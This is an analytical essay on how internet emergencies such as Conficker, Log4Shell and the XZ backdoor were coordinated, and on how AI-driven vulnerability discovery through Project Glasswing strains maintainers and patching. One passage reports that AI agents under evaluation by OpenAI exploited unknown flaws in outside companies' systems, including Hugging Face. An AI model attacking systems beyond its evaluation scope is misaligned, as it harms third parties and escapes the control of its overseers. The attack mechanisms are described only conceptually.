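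Further down the DNS hierarchy, progress has been slow. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, puts validation at 36% and secure delegation at 7% in 2025. As CircleID explains, the validation figure counts users' queries that pass through a resolver that checks signatures, which mostly depends on their internet provider, while the delegation figure counts domains whose owners have signed them.

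Signing domains with DNSSEC is fiddly manual work, and mistakes can take a website offline. Several country registries, including Switzerland's and Sweden's, have automated it. Registries for generic endings need ICANN's approval to automate it, and .com alone has 159 million domains, 42% of the world's total. The IETF spent a long time gathering comments before it published guidelines that could help them do so. The formal bodies were slower than the meeting at Microsoft, but they had a harder job. The patch needed a few vendors to agree, whereas DNSSEC needs registries, hosting companies and the owners of hundreds of millions of domains to act separately.

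### The Conficker worm

Conficker, like the Morris worm of 1988, spread by itself from one computer to another. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on October 23, 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. One security firm estimated in January 2009 that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch. Millions of computers couldn't get it because they ran pirated copies of Windows.

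Every day, each computer infected with Conficker calculated the same list of 250 meaningless domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could run the same calculation, register one of the names, and take command of the infected computers. Researchers who took the worm apart could calculate the lists in advance too, so defenders could stop the author from sending instructions by registering every name first.

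In late 2008, the security firm FireEye registered domain names to disrupt Srizbi, a network of hijacked computers. This worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford the names. The effort against Conficker, another such network, was heading toward the same problem. Support Intelligence, a small company, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense, and on January 28, 2009, it asked ICANN for help with the cost. Meanwhile, Microsoft approached Neustar, which ran the .biz registry. Neustar concluded that one person couldn't carry this burden and took the problem to ICANN's security staff.

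Many of the people needed to block Conficker's domain names were about to attend a meeting on DNS security in Atlanta, planned before anyone knew how serious the worm was. Microsoft, the FBI, researchers, ICANN's managers and lawyers, and the companies behind .com, .org, .info and .biz agreed there on February 3 to block the names together, according to *Conficker Summary and Review*, written for ICANN (Piscitello, 2010). They became the Conficker Working Group. When the group went public on February 12, it had registered every name on Conficker's lists for the next ten days.

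Nobody had appointed the group, but ICANN gave it some authority. Registries for generic domain endings operate under contracts with ICANN, so ICANN could waive the fees and rules that hindered them, which it had never been asked to do before. ICANN had no similar power over country registries. The group worried most about China's .cn, whose operator has close ties to the government, but the Chinese authorities agreed to cooperate as soon as a local holiday was over.

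The worm's author responded within weeks with a new version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, spread over 110 top-level domains, most of them country domains. ICANN had never tried to reach all of the country registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. Some registries wanted a court order, which is hard to apply to a list that changes daily. One accused ICANN of threatening it. But the great majority cooperated, and on April 1 the group had the names blocked and nothing happened.

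The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security paid for, calls this cooperation unprecedented. That seems fair, but it is harder to say how much harm the group prevented. In March it missed two or three domain names (the Rendon Group gives both figures), and close to a million computers ended up with the new version. That version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, without using domain names. On April 8 the author used this route to install other malware, including fake security software. So the group never fully shut the author out, but it did keep millions of computers with older versions out of reach. Nearly all of the 15 members whom the Rendon Group interviewed considered that a success, though they were judging their own work.

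They were much harsher about the clean-up, which one called an "absolute failure". Piscitello cites an estimate of about seven million infected systems in October 2009. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million still infected six years after the outbreak. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes security teams still finding old malware in the Windows computers that run industrial equipment. A few hundred specialists could block domain names, but cleaning the computers required action from millions of owners, most of whom did not know anything was wrong. The group could reach them only through internet providers, and its contacts with the providers were patchy.

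The work also exhausted the group. Many members worked nights and weekends on top of full-time jobs and had no time to double-check the lists. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. Nobody could assign tasks because, as one member put it, anyone who felt forced would quit. Some country registries later stopped blocking domain names, citing the cost and doubts about whether their own laws allowed it.

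One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". This is an exaggeration, because the group relied on a federally funded analysis of the worm by the research institute SRI International, and FBI staff were in touch from the start. But most of those who commented told the Rendon Group that they passed information to the government and got nothing back. Anyone who wants governments to lead future responses has to explain why this would change.

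ICANN responded by creating a fast procedure for registries to request contract waivers during a security emergency. It also proposed a permanent DNS emergency team, but other DNS organizations objected, and ICANN never set it up.

### The 2015 workshop on attack response

By 2015 the people who handled such emergencies knew they couldn't keep improvising. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that oversees the technical direction of the IETF's work, and the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports internet standards, held a one-day workshop alongside FIRST's annual conference. About 50 people came, including representatives of national response teams, network operators, vendors and the registries that hand out internet addresses. Some of these groups had never worked together. *CARIS* (Moriarty and Ford, 2017) reports the discussion.

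Its most common theme was that "trust is personal". People shared sensitive information with individuals they knew, often over a beer, and these circles broke down when they grew too large. Observers remarked that small cabals seemed to run the sharing groups, and nobody disputed this. Participants were more eager to receive information than to give it. They had found government involvement unproductive, and some said that state surveillance had damaged trust between communities. Participants who dealt with botnets and with attacks that flood a site with traffic reported less trouble, probably because they had so much practice working together.

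The workshop's participants suggested modest follow-up work: clearer guidance on basic network security, better formats for exchanging data, and a directory of groups that share information. A second workshop followed in 2019, and its report, *CARIS2 Report* (Moriarty, 2020), states that coordination of incident response "currently does not scale". The organizers estimated a worldwide shortage of about three million security professionals and assumed that training could not close the gap, so they looked for protocols and automated defenses that would need fewer people.

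The participants also looked at shared formats, which are what standards bodies are best at producing. IODEF, an IETF format for describing incidents, had several implementations but few users. Many organizations did not want to disclose their incidents. Moriarty's list of what helped coordination included trust between individuals and company profit, with a warning that company interests may shift. A proposed research group on the subject had not started when the report came out. The IETF marked the original workshop group as concluded in 2025, but this was only an administrative step.

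The participants in these discussions chose to attend, so we can't tell from them how often trust fails. But the discussions took place within the formal bodies' own circle, and the participants did not think the bodies had solved the problem.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in the design of processors. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts that work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a malicious program could use them to read data it should not have access to. The flaws affected most computers and phones.

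Google's security team, Project Zero, told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors on June 1, 2017. Over the next seven months, those companies and a few large customers and software makers prepared fixes in secret. Several academic and commercial researchers found the flaws independently and joined the embargo. The companies had planned to publish on January 9, 2018, but they published on January 3 after outsiders grew suspicious of unusual changes to the Linux kernel and the press reported the story.

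The chipmakers decided who would learn of the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws before the public did, and they told few organizations. Intel told members of Congress in February 2018 that it had not informed US cybersecurity officials before the flaws became public because it had seen no sign of attacks. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. CERT/CC was not told in advance either, and its first public notice recommended replacing the processor, advice it soon withdrew. Several smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news and set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do.

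The secrecy also hindered the people writing fixes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, complained that Intel had kept the Linux distributors apart, so each worked on its own version and the kernel's developers could not discuss the work with each other until late in the year. In January Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made some computers restart unexpectedly. The kernel developers later wrote a procedure for handling hardware flaws that are still secret, with named contacts and a private mailing list for each case.

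It is hard to count how many systems were repaired, because protection required changes to operating systems, browsers and the processors' internal code. Some variants of Spectre can't be removed without new hardware. No large attack using the flaws has come to light, so the embargo may have achieved its main purpose. But people outside the embargo had to catch up in a few days on work that others had done over seven months.

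### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java component that programs use to keep a log of events. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. On November 24, 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately told them about a flaw that became known as Log4Shell. Log4j would treat certain text in a message as an instruction to fetch and run code from elsewhere, so an attacker could often exploit it just by getting a program to log that text. Alibaba Cloud later got into trouble with the Chinese authorities over its handling of the matter.

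The volunteers were testing a fix when details and a working exploit became public on December 9. They released the fix the next day. The internet company Cloudflare later found signs of attacks dating from December 1. Further problems led the maintainers to publish three more versions before the end of the month, so many operators had to patch repeatedly.

CISA took on more of the coordination here than any government body had in the earlier cases. It held calls with large technology companies through a partnership it had set up that summer, and it kept a public list of affected products that anyone could add to. On December 17 it ordered federal civilian agencies to fix or disconnect affected systems within six days. The order did not apply to hospitals, private companies or anyone abroad.

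In its first investigation, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, studied the response to the Log4j vulnerability and heard from about 80 organizations. In July 2022, the board reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j and had found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. It was much less positive about repair. Many organizations did not know where they used Log4j, because other products contained it. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on the response, which delayed other security work. The board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unrepaired copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

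The Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to demand documents and relied on voluntary cooperation, so organizations that had handled the Log4j flaw badly could keep that to themselves. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, and the United States lost its closest equivalent to an accident investigator for computer security.

Scans of customers' systems by the security company Tenable are consistent with the board's forecast. About one in ten of the servers, applications and other assets it checked were vulnerable in December 2021. By October 2022 the share had dropped to 2.5%, which is good compared with the other cases. But 72% of the organizations still had at least one vulnerable system. Some had fixed every system and then reintroduced the flaw by installing software that contained an old copy of the flawed code.

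### The XZ Utils backdoor

Somebody deliberately planted the flaw in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. One tired volunteer had maintained the project for years. From 2021 a person or group using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in February and March 2024, released two versions containing a hidden backdoor. On some systems it would have let its owner run commands through the service that administrators use to log in remotely.

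Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also develops the PostgreSQL database, noticed during unrelated speed tests that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. He wrote first to Debian's security team, because he thought the problem was Debian's own, and then to the private mailing list for Linux distributors. One distributor informed CISA, and Red Hat assigned a CVE identifier. Freund published his findings on March 29, about a day after his first report. The distributors went back to older versions of XZ Utils almost immediately.

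Once Freund had raised the alarm, the response went as well as anyone could hope. The people on the list already knew one another and controlled the packages, and the bad versions had mostly reached only test releases, so very few system owners had to do anything. This is the strongest evidence in the record for setting up a trusted channel before an emergency.

The XZ Utils case also shows how that kind of trust can be abused. Jia Tan became a maintainer the way respected contributors normally do, by being helpful for a long time. The sponsors and vouching that FIRST and the distributors' lists require might have made this harder, but XZ Utils was one volunteer's project and had no such requirements. No governance body or routine check found the backdoor. If Freund had ignored the delay, the backdoored versions would probably have gone into stable releases that companies run on their servers.

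### HTTP/2 Rapid Reset

HTTP/2, the version of the web's basic protocol that the IETF published in 2015, lets a browser send many requests over one connection and cancel those it no longer needs. Servers limit how many requests can be open at once, but a canceled request stops counting toward the limit even though the server has already begun work on it. In August 2023 attackers exploited this to overload websites. Google measured a peak of 398 million requests per second, Cloudflare 201 million and Amazon Web Services 155 million, far above earlier records.

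The three companies carry so much of the web's traffic that they saw the attacks early, and they had enough capacity to survive them while they built defenses. They shared their findings with each other, privately told web server makers, and published together on October 10, about six weeks after the attacks began. Many server makers released updates at the same time. Secrecy kept others from copying the method before the updates were ready, though it did little against the original attackers, who already knew it.

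The companies' authority came from controlling their own networks, which let them protect every website behind those networks without asking its owner. Independent server operators had to install an update themselves, and there is no reliable count of how many did.

The companies stopped the attacks within weeks, and the standards community's work came afterward. The HTTP/2 standard already advised software makers to track and limit the use of features that a client could abuse, so most of the repair consisted of better limits in individual programs. Engineers from Mozilla and Cloudflare proposed counting requests in a way closer to HTTP/3, the newer version of the protocol. This would have addressed the weakness more directly, but the draft expired without becoming a standard. Two years after the attacks, the protocol still had much the same weakness. In August 2025, researchers at Tel Aviv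 University published a variant of the attack, MadeYouReset, that makes the server cancel the requests itself. This time CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure.

### Who did the work

The table sets the six cases side by side.

| Emergency | Who brought people together, and with what authority | Time taken | What got out early | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, 2008 | Kaminsky and Vixie, with none; CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors | 14 weeks from meeting to patch | Full details, 13 days after the patch | 25% of one set of servers still vulnerable after a month |
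| Conficker, 2008–2010 | Researchers, Microsoft and Neustar, with none; ICANN had contracts with generic registries only | About 10 weeks from the worm's appearance to a working group | The group's work was largely public | About 7 million systems still infected in October 2009, nearly a million after six years |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–2018 | Google and the chipmakers, through control of the products and the information | 7 months | Enough clues to force publication six days early | No good count; some variants need new hardware |
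| Log4Shell, 2021 | Apache's volunteers for the fix; CISA for the response, with power over federal civilian agencies | 16 days from report to fix | An exploit, the day before the fix | Down from 10% to 2.5% of the assets that Tenable checked in ten months |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Freund, through the distributors' private list, with none | About a day | Nothing known | Distributors withdrew the bad versions almost at once |
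| HTTP/2 Rapid Reset, 2023 | Google, Cloudflare and Amazon, through control of their networks | About six weeks | Attackers already had the method | Large networks protected their customers; no good count elsewhere |

The responses began with someone who knew whom to call or with a company that controlled the affected product or network, and never with one of the technical governance bodies. Personal trust and a few large firms have the better record on the narrow question of who starts an emergency response.

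The bodies mattered more once the response had begun. Kaminsky and Vixie could fill a meeting room, but they needed CERT/CC to find 150 vendors. Without ICANN, the Conficker group would have run out of money or domain names. The DNS flaw, Spectre and Meltdown were all design flaws that many vendors had to fix in secret. CERT/CC ran the notifications for the DNS flaw in 2008, but the companies handling Spectre and Meltdown left it out in 2017. Afterward, the smaller cloud providers had nobody to turn to, and CERT/CC itself gave poor advice. The comparison is imperfect because processors are harder to fix than DNS software, but it suggests that friends and large firms tend to inform the people they already deal with, while a coordinator's job is to look for the others.

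None of them could do much about the last step, getting people to apply the fix. Across the six cases, the best predictor of how quickly repairs were finished is how many people had to act after the fix existed. XZ Utils required action from a few distributors and was over in days, while Conficker required it from millions of computer owners and still wasn't over after six years. Better coordination among experts shortens the time to a fix, but it does little for a hospital that doesn't know it has Log4j. Companies have an advantage at this step where they run the machines themselves, as internet providers did with resolvers, and governments have one where they can give orders.

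The responders also faced only one emergency at a time. Specialists could drop other work for a few weeks, but a single worm still exhausted many of the people who fought it. The Rendon Group asked what would happen when several major threats existed at the same time, and Piscitello pointed out that DNS responders had never faced that situation.

The record is also biased toward success. Coordination that never forms leaves few traces, because there is no group to interview or to write the history. MIT Technology Review asked what would have happened in 2008 if Kaminsky had not had friends in the right places. He might have become one of the finders who can't reach anyone and give up, leaving no case to study. The failed attempt against Srizbi is documented mainly as background to Conficker. Participants or their employers also wrote much of the record. Faber's study is CERT/CC's account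 of its own work, and Piscitello's is ICANN's account of its own. Piscitello admits that nobody kept systematic records during the Conficker response.

These six cases show that voluntary coordination is possible and what it tends to need, but not how often it happens. They probably make it look more common than it is. The XZ Utils backdoor is known because one engineer happened to notice it, and nobody knows how many others are still in place.

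## What AI has changed, and where the work piles up

Before 2026, an emergency meant many experts working on one flaw. With AI models, a few maintainers may now face dozens of flaws at once. Each flaw creates work at four stages: finding it, checking that it is real and new, writing and testing a fix, and installing the fix wherever the software runs. A central office can save time on checking by removing duplicates and false reports, but it can't write patches unless it employs programmers, and it can't install them on a hospital's servers. The case for each kind of coordinator therefore depends on which stage is short of people.

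### More flaws than anyone forecast

In February, FIRST's (2026) median forecast was that 59,427 flaws would receive CVE identifiers during the year, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. In June, FIRST raised the forecast to about 66,000. Salivio (2026) reported in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* that disclosures were running 46.3% above the level projected earlier in the year, and gave the February median as the earlier forecast. These numbers don't fit together, because 66,000 is only 11% above 59,427.

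The 46.3% overshoot is measured against a baseline far below the median forecast that FIRST announced. Jerry Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, showed the calculation in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026). It uses monthly projections that add up to 43,757 flaws for the year, a total Gamblin calls the February forecast. The projections for January to April came to 13,873 flaws, and the CVE Program published 20,293, which is 46.3% more. The 43,757 total is an odd baseline, since the program had published about 48,000 flaws in 2025 and few people expected a decline. If the announced median is spread over the months in the same proportions, it implies about 18,800 flaws by the end of April, and the published count was about 8% above that.

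Gamblin attributed most of the excess to changes in who was numbering flaws. GitHub assigned 4,313 identifiers in those four months, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was numbering old, unnumbered advisories. The security company VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that no other authority has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Together, these increases account for about 4,340 of the 6,420 flaws above the baseline, or two thirds. Many of these flaws were therefore newly cataloged rather than newly discovered.

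The flaws also looked less dangerous than the total suggested. Gamblin counted a flaw as needing urgent action if CISA listed it as exploited or if its EPSS score, FIRST's estimate of the chance of exploitation, was above 10%. By that test, fewer than 1% of the flaws to which he expected GitHub and VulnCheck to assign CVE numbers in the rest of the year would qualify. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), FIRST's forecasting team concluded more broadly that the bottlenecks are now triage, validation and response rather than finding flaws.

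The cataloging explanation fits the spring better than the autumn. Gamblin's revised model allowed for 5,784 flaws in October, but Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 16,949. They counted 89,749 from January to October, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. In late September experts were projecting 96,000 for the year, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*, and the count passed that figure in mid-November. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives counts from November 13 and 14 of 100,222 by VulnCheck and 97,664 by the tracking site CVE.ICU. If November and December each match October, the year will end at about 123,600, above the top of FIRST's February interval.

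GitHub and VulnCheck still contributed to this later growth, as did Oracle, Microsoft, Chrome and the Linux kernel. The six issuers account for two thirds of the year's increase. The number of flaws that vendors and projects recorded in their own software rose 2.8-fold, while the number third parties recorded rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI search so far.

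Nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder, but this is a minimum because most records don't name any tool. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told *The Register* that AI-assisted search drives "a majority of what we're seeing", according to Cornelißen. Finding flaws clearly takes less experience now. From January to October, CVE records credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or teams who had never received one before. Gibson complained that good vulnerability researchers are scarce, but the shortage may now be more in checking reports than in finding flaws.

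### Project Glasswing

The best evidence on what happens after an AI model finds software flaws comes from Project Glasswing. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public but giving it to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work on their own software and on open source code. IBM joined in May, and on June 2 Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations. Mythos had a large lead at the time in writing working exploits. It scored 57.2 on a US government test of that skill, compared with 40.7 for the best public American model and 21.4 for a leading Chinese model.

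Because the model's release was restricted, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) could compare firms that had it with firms that did not. The first group was the twelve partners and IBM, and the second was 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo, that Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, counted the flaws each firm disclosed every month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. The study used difference-in-differences, a method that tests whether disclosures grew faster in one group than in the other. It assumes that both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate without Mythos.

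On this comparison, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%. Each firm had published about 29 flaws a month before the launch, and access to Mythos added about 36 more a month. Disclosures of serious flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier number. Memory errors are easy for a model to confirm because they make a program crash, but disclosures rose about as much for flaws that require an understanding of what the software is supposed to do, such as a missing permission check.

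Mosk tested whether the firms were simply publishing a backlog of flaws they already knew about. Old flaws should show a long gap between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it, but the median gap fell from 75 days to 22. The number of flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, as one would expect if those teams had a much better tool.

The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size depends on the comparison. Mosk found no effect when he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, and dropping any single Glasswing firm changed little. But when he replaced the Chinese firms with 26 large firms from elsewhere, the estimated increase fell to about 40%, with weaker statistical support. He ended that comparison in May because some of the 26 may have received Mythos in June, so it covers only the first two months. The Chinese firms can't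 have received the model, but most are much smaller and disclose under different rules.

#### Fixes and exploits

If people were the bottleneck, fixes should have slowed as findings doubled. Mosk first checked the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, reports them to vendors and records when the vendor ships a fix. Glasswing vendors did not become slower than others at fixing these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Mosk also checked Linux distributions, which took a median of one day to ship fixes for Glasswing flaws, the same as before.

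Lbath and colleagues found a similar result over a longer period. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time vendors took to fix vulnerabilities reported by the Zero Day Initiative was between 96 and 119 days. Both studies use Zero Day Initiative data, so they don't independently confirm each other. In the most recent quarter the median rose to 148 days, the highest in the series. This may be a sign of strain, but the figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

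More seriously, both measures include only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, and that most remained undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. At that pace, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. Some findings may be duplicates, and partners may speed up, but a large backlog could exist without appearing in the measured repair times. Mosk acknowledges this and suggests that fixing flaws may become the bottleneck.

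The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, about two thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%. This does not necessarily mean the firms became safer, because the share can fall simply when firms disclose more flaws and attackers exploit the same number. Relative to the 26 large firms from elsewhere, the number of exploited flaws did not change.

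A rough calculation from Mosk's averages shows how the share of flaws exploited can fall without making anyone safer from attack. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.7%. With 36 more disclosures per firm each month, the total becomes about 850. If attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 0.8%.

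So Mosk's evidence supports only the conclusion that attackers weren't using the extra flaws. Fixing them may still have prevented later attacks. If so, the number of zero-days in these firms' products should eventually fall, but there are only about four a month, so six months is too short to detect much. Mosk calls the decline in the share of flaws exploited suggestive, and his data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

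#### Where the outside researchers went

Large vendors pay independent researchers for each valid flaw they report. Those researchers had no access to Mythos, and from April they were competing with vendors that had it. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Researchers were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

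Mosk sees this as a benefit for everyone else, since human attention moved to code that the model had not yet reached. It also moves checking and fixing to vendors who may have fewer engineers. Both effects are small, because only 981 researchers had done more than half of their work on Glasswing code, and by Mosk's averages they would together send about 30 more reports a month to all those other vendors. Part of the decline may also continue a drift that began in 2025. Meanwhile, reports from outsiders to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credits in 2024.

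Mosk's results cover some of the world's richest companies repairing their own products. He does not observe when users installed the fixes. He also can't say much about projects that a few volunteers maintain, where the person who finds a flaw is not the one who fixes it.

### The load on maintainers

OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relies on, used to receive about 9 messages a month in its security inbox and now receives about 70. If each report takes four hours to check, the monthly work has grown from 36 hours, less than a quarter of one full-time job, to 280 hours, almost two full-time jobs. If the three volunteers from the compression library faced the same increase, each would go from 12 hours of checking a month to 93, or more than 20 hours a week.

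Suppose that half of the 70 reports are duplicates and that someone else removes them. This saves the maintainers a lot of time, but checking still takes 140 hours, nearly four times the old load. If they have to spot the duplicates themselves, at half an hour each, they lose 17.5 of the hours saved.

The saving shrinks further once fixes are included. If 20 of the 35 distinct flaws are real, and each takes ten hours to fix, test and release, the maintainers need another 200 hours with or without the duplicates. Removing duplicates then cuts their total from 480 hours to 340, or 29%. The four hours, the ten hours and the share of real flaws are all assumptions. Whatever their exact values, removing duplicates saves only checking time, so it helps least where most reports turn out to be real.

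That share varies widely between projects and has been changing. curl's maintainers confirmed only about 5% of reports in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues, while wolfSSL, another encryption library, confirmed 97%. A filter that stopped every invalid report would have removed almost all of curl's load, but only about two reports in 70 at wolfSSL. curl has since moved closer to wolfSSL, and in 2026 the maintainer who had complained about invalid reports described a high volume of good ones. This weakens the case for a clearinghouse that only filters, since better AI models leave it with fewer invalid reports to remove.

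Better models may produce more duplicate security reports. A central office could match duplicates before they reached a busy project such as the Linux kernel, whose private security list Torvalds called almost unmanageable because of them.

Maintainers fix reports from some programs far more often than reports from others, as the table shows using figures from Lbath and colleagues. In the first three programs, the finder selected and checked reports closely before sending them, while the other programs sent reports in bulk.

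| Program | Flaws reported | Flaws fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, Google's human research team (2019–2021) | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, an older automated tester for the Linux kernel, within 90 days (2019–2023) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
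| Patch the Planet, an AI-era reporting program | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that maintainers are overwhelmed by volume. The programs choose different targets and report flaws of different severity, and maintainers have had only weeks or months to fix many of the most recently reported flaws. syzbot's 26% also predates today's AI models, so maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed when machines found far fewer flaws.

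Maintainers had fixed 24% of the flaws that Patch the Planet reported and merged 69% of the patches it submitted. The difference may mean that maintainers lack help writing and testing fixes, since a tested fix leaves them less to do than a description of a problem. But Patch the Planet may also have written patches only for the easier flaws.

GitHub and Microsoft tried to do the checking for maintainers in a pilot codenamed MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe it in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The pilot started with thousands of raw AI findings and sent six open source projects 99 checked, private reports. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, checking them at four hours each would have taken 8,000 hours, or about four people working for a year. At the same rate, the 99 reports would take 396 hours, or 66 for each project. GitHub and Microsoft can use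 software to do much of that checking, but few volunteer projects could set up such software themselves. The 99 reports still leave up to 99 fixes to write, and Wolf and Cochran think fixes are what maintainers need next.

AI can write fixes too. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open source projects. OpenAI had to withdraw 0.53% of the fixes from Defense Factory, its repair system for selected partners. Lbath and colleagues found less evidence on patching than on discovery, and most of the patching evidence comes from the organizations that built the systems. They also warn that a patch can pass a project's tests and still be wrong, because it can stop one exploit without removing the underlying mistake. Someone who knows the code still has to decide whether to accept each patch.

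Checking can delay reports to maintainers. By May, Mythos's users had flagged more than 23,000 suspected flaws in open source projects. Independent firms had assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6%. Given that rate, the unchecked remainder probably contains many thousands of real flaws, which stay open for others to find while checking continues.

### Attackers and the time to install

Researchers have shown that AI can carry out serious attacks, but it is harder to show how often criminals and spies use it that way. Lbath and colleagues found confirmed incidents in which attackers used AI agents, but no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to such agents. Some of the clearest cases come from AI companies' own tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating found and exploited previously unknown flaws in outside companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face,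 which hosts AI models. Hugging Face and the evaluation group METR confirmed this independently. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks.

Google's threat researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited from January to August, more than the 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig. They think attackers may be using AI to compare patches with the old code and write exploits for flaws that vendors have already fixed, which could be easier than finding new ones. Their main example shows how AI can speed up defenders' work and still leave users exposed. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. Within four days of the disclosure, one group was exploiting it, and within seven days another five groups had joined.

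The number of exploited flaws has risen, though by less than the total. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws by November 27, up from 224 a year earlier. VulnCheck, which keeps a broader list, puts the exploited share of all flaws at a steady 1.4% or so. A steady share of a doubled total would mean about twice as many exploited flaws. Gamblin's statement in May that "volume is not burden" is therefore only partly right, because most of the additional flaws are harmless in practice but the number that aren't has still grown. Attackers may also exploit some of the others later, since an attack on a newly published flaw can take months to come to light.

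#### How fast attackers act

Attackers were already fast before AI models could find flaws in real software. The security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023. For 2025 the estimate was minus 7 days, because so many attacks began before there was a patch. CISA's list shows less change. Among flaws added within 90 days of publication, the median delay between publication and listing has been 2 to 5 days every year since 2022, and Lbath and colleagues found no trend in 2026. According to figures from the security company Rapid7, 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

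Defenders are much slower. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organizations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, and earlier work in which a patch for desktop software took more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Automatic updates help, but perhaps less than hoped. In one study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers, silent updates took 27 days to reach half of them, and manual updates took 41. Both are too slow if attackers typically need less than a week.

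AI could widen this gap. In one demonstration, Mythos used public patches to write working exploits for browser engines within hours. Checking and fixing may limit how many flaws become public, but for the flaws attackers actually use, installing patches may already be the bigger bottleneck.

#### When attackers get the same models

Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but its value depends on how long attackers must wait for a comparable model. Attackers can't buy access to Mythos, but they can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without the developer's supervision. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about four to ten months. Lbath and colleagues compared scores on twelve security benchmarks and estimated a gap of about eight months. The UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven.

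On some tasks, open-weight models have lagged by only a few months. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM 5.3 in August 2026, four months after Mythos reached its first partners. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 developed complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Documented results on real software usually take longer to appear. By that measure, open-weight systems followed the first expert-level discovery agents by about 14 months, though that delay includes the time it takes someone to run a test and publish it.

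This limits what Mosk can show about attacks. His data on exploitation within three months only cover flaws published through June, before GLM 5.3 existed. Defenders had the better model during that period, and the balance could change once attackers catch up.

#### Other ways in

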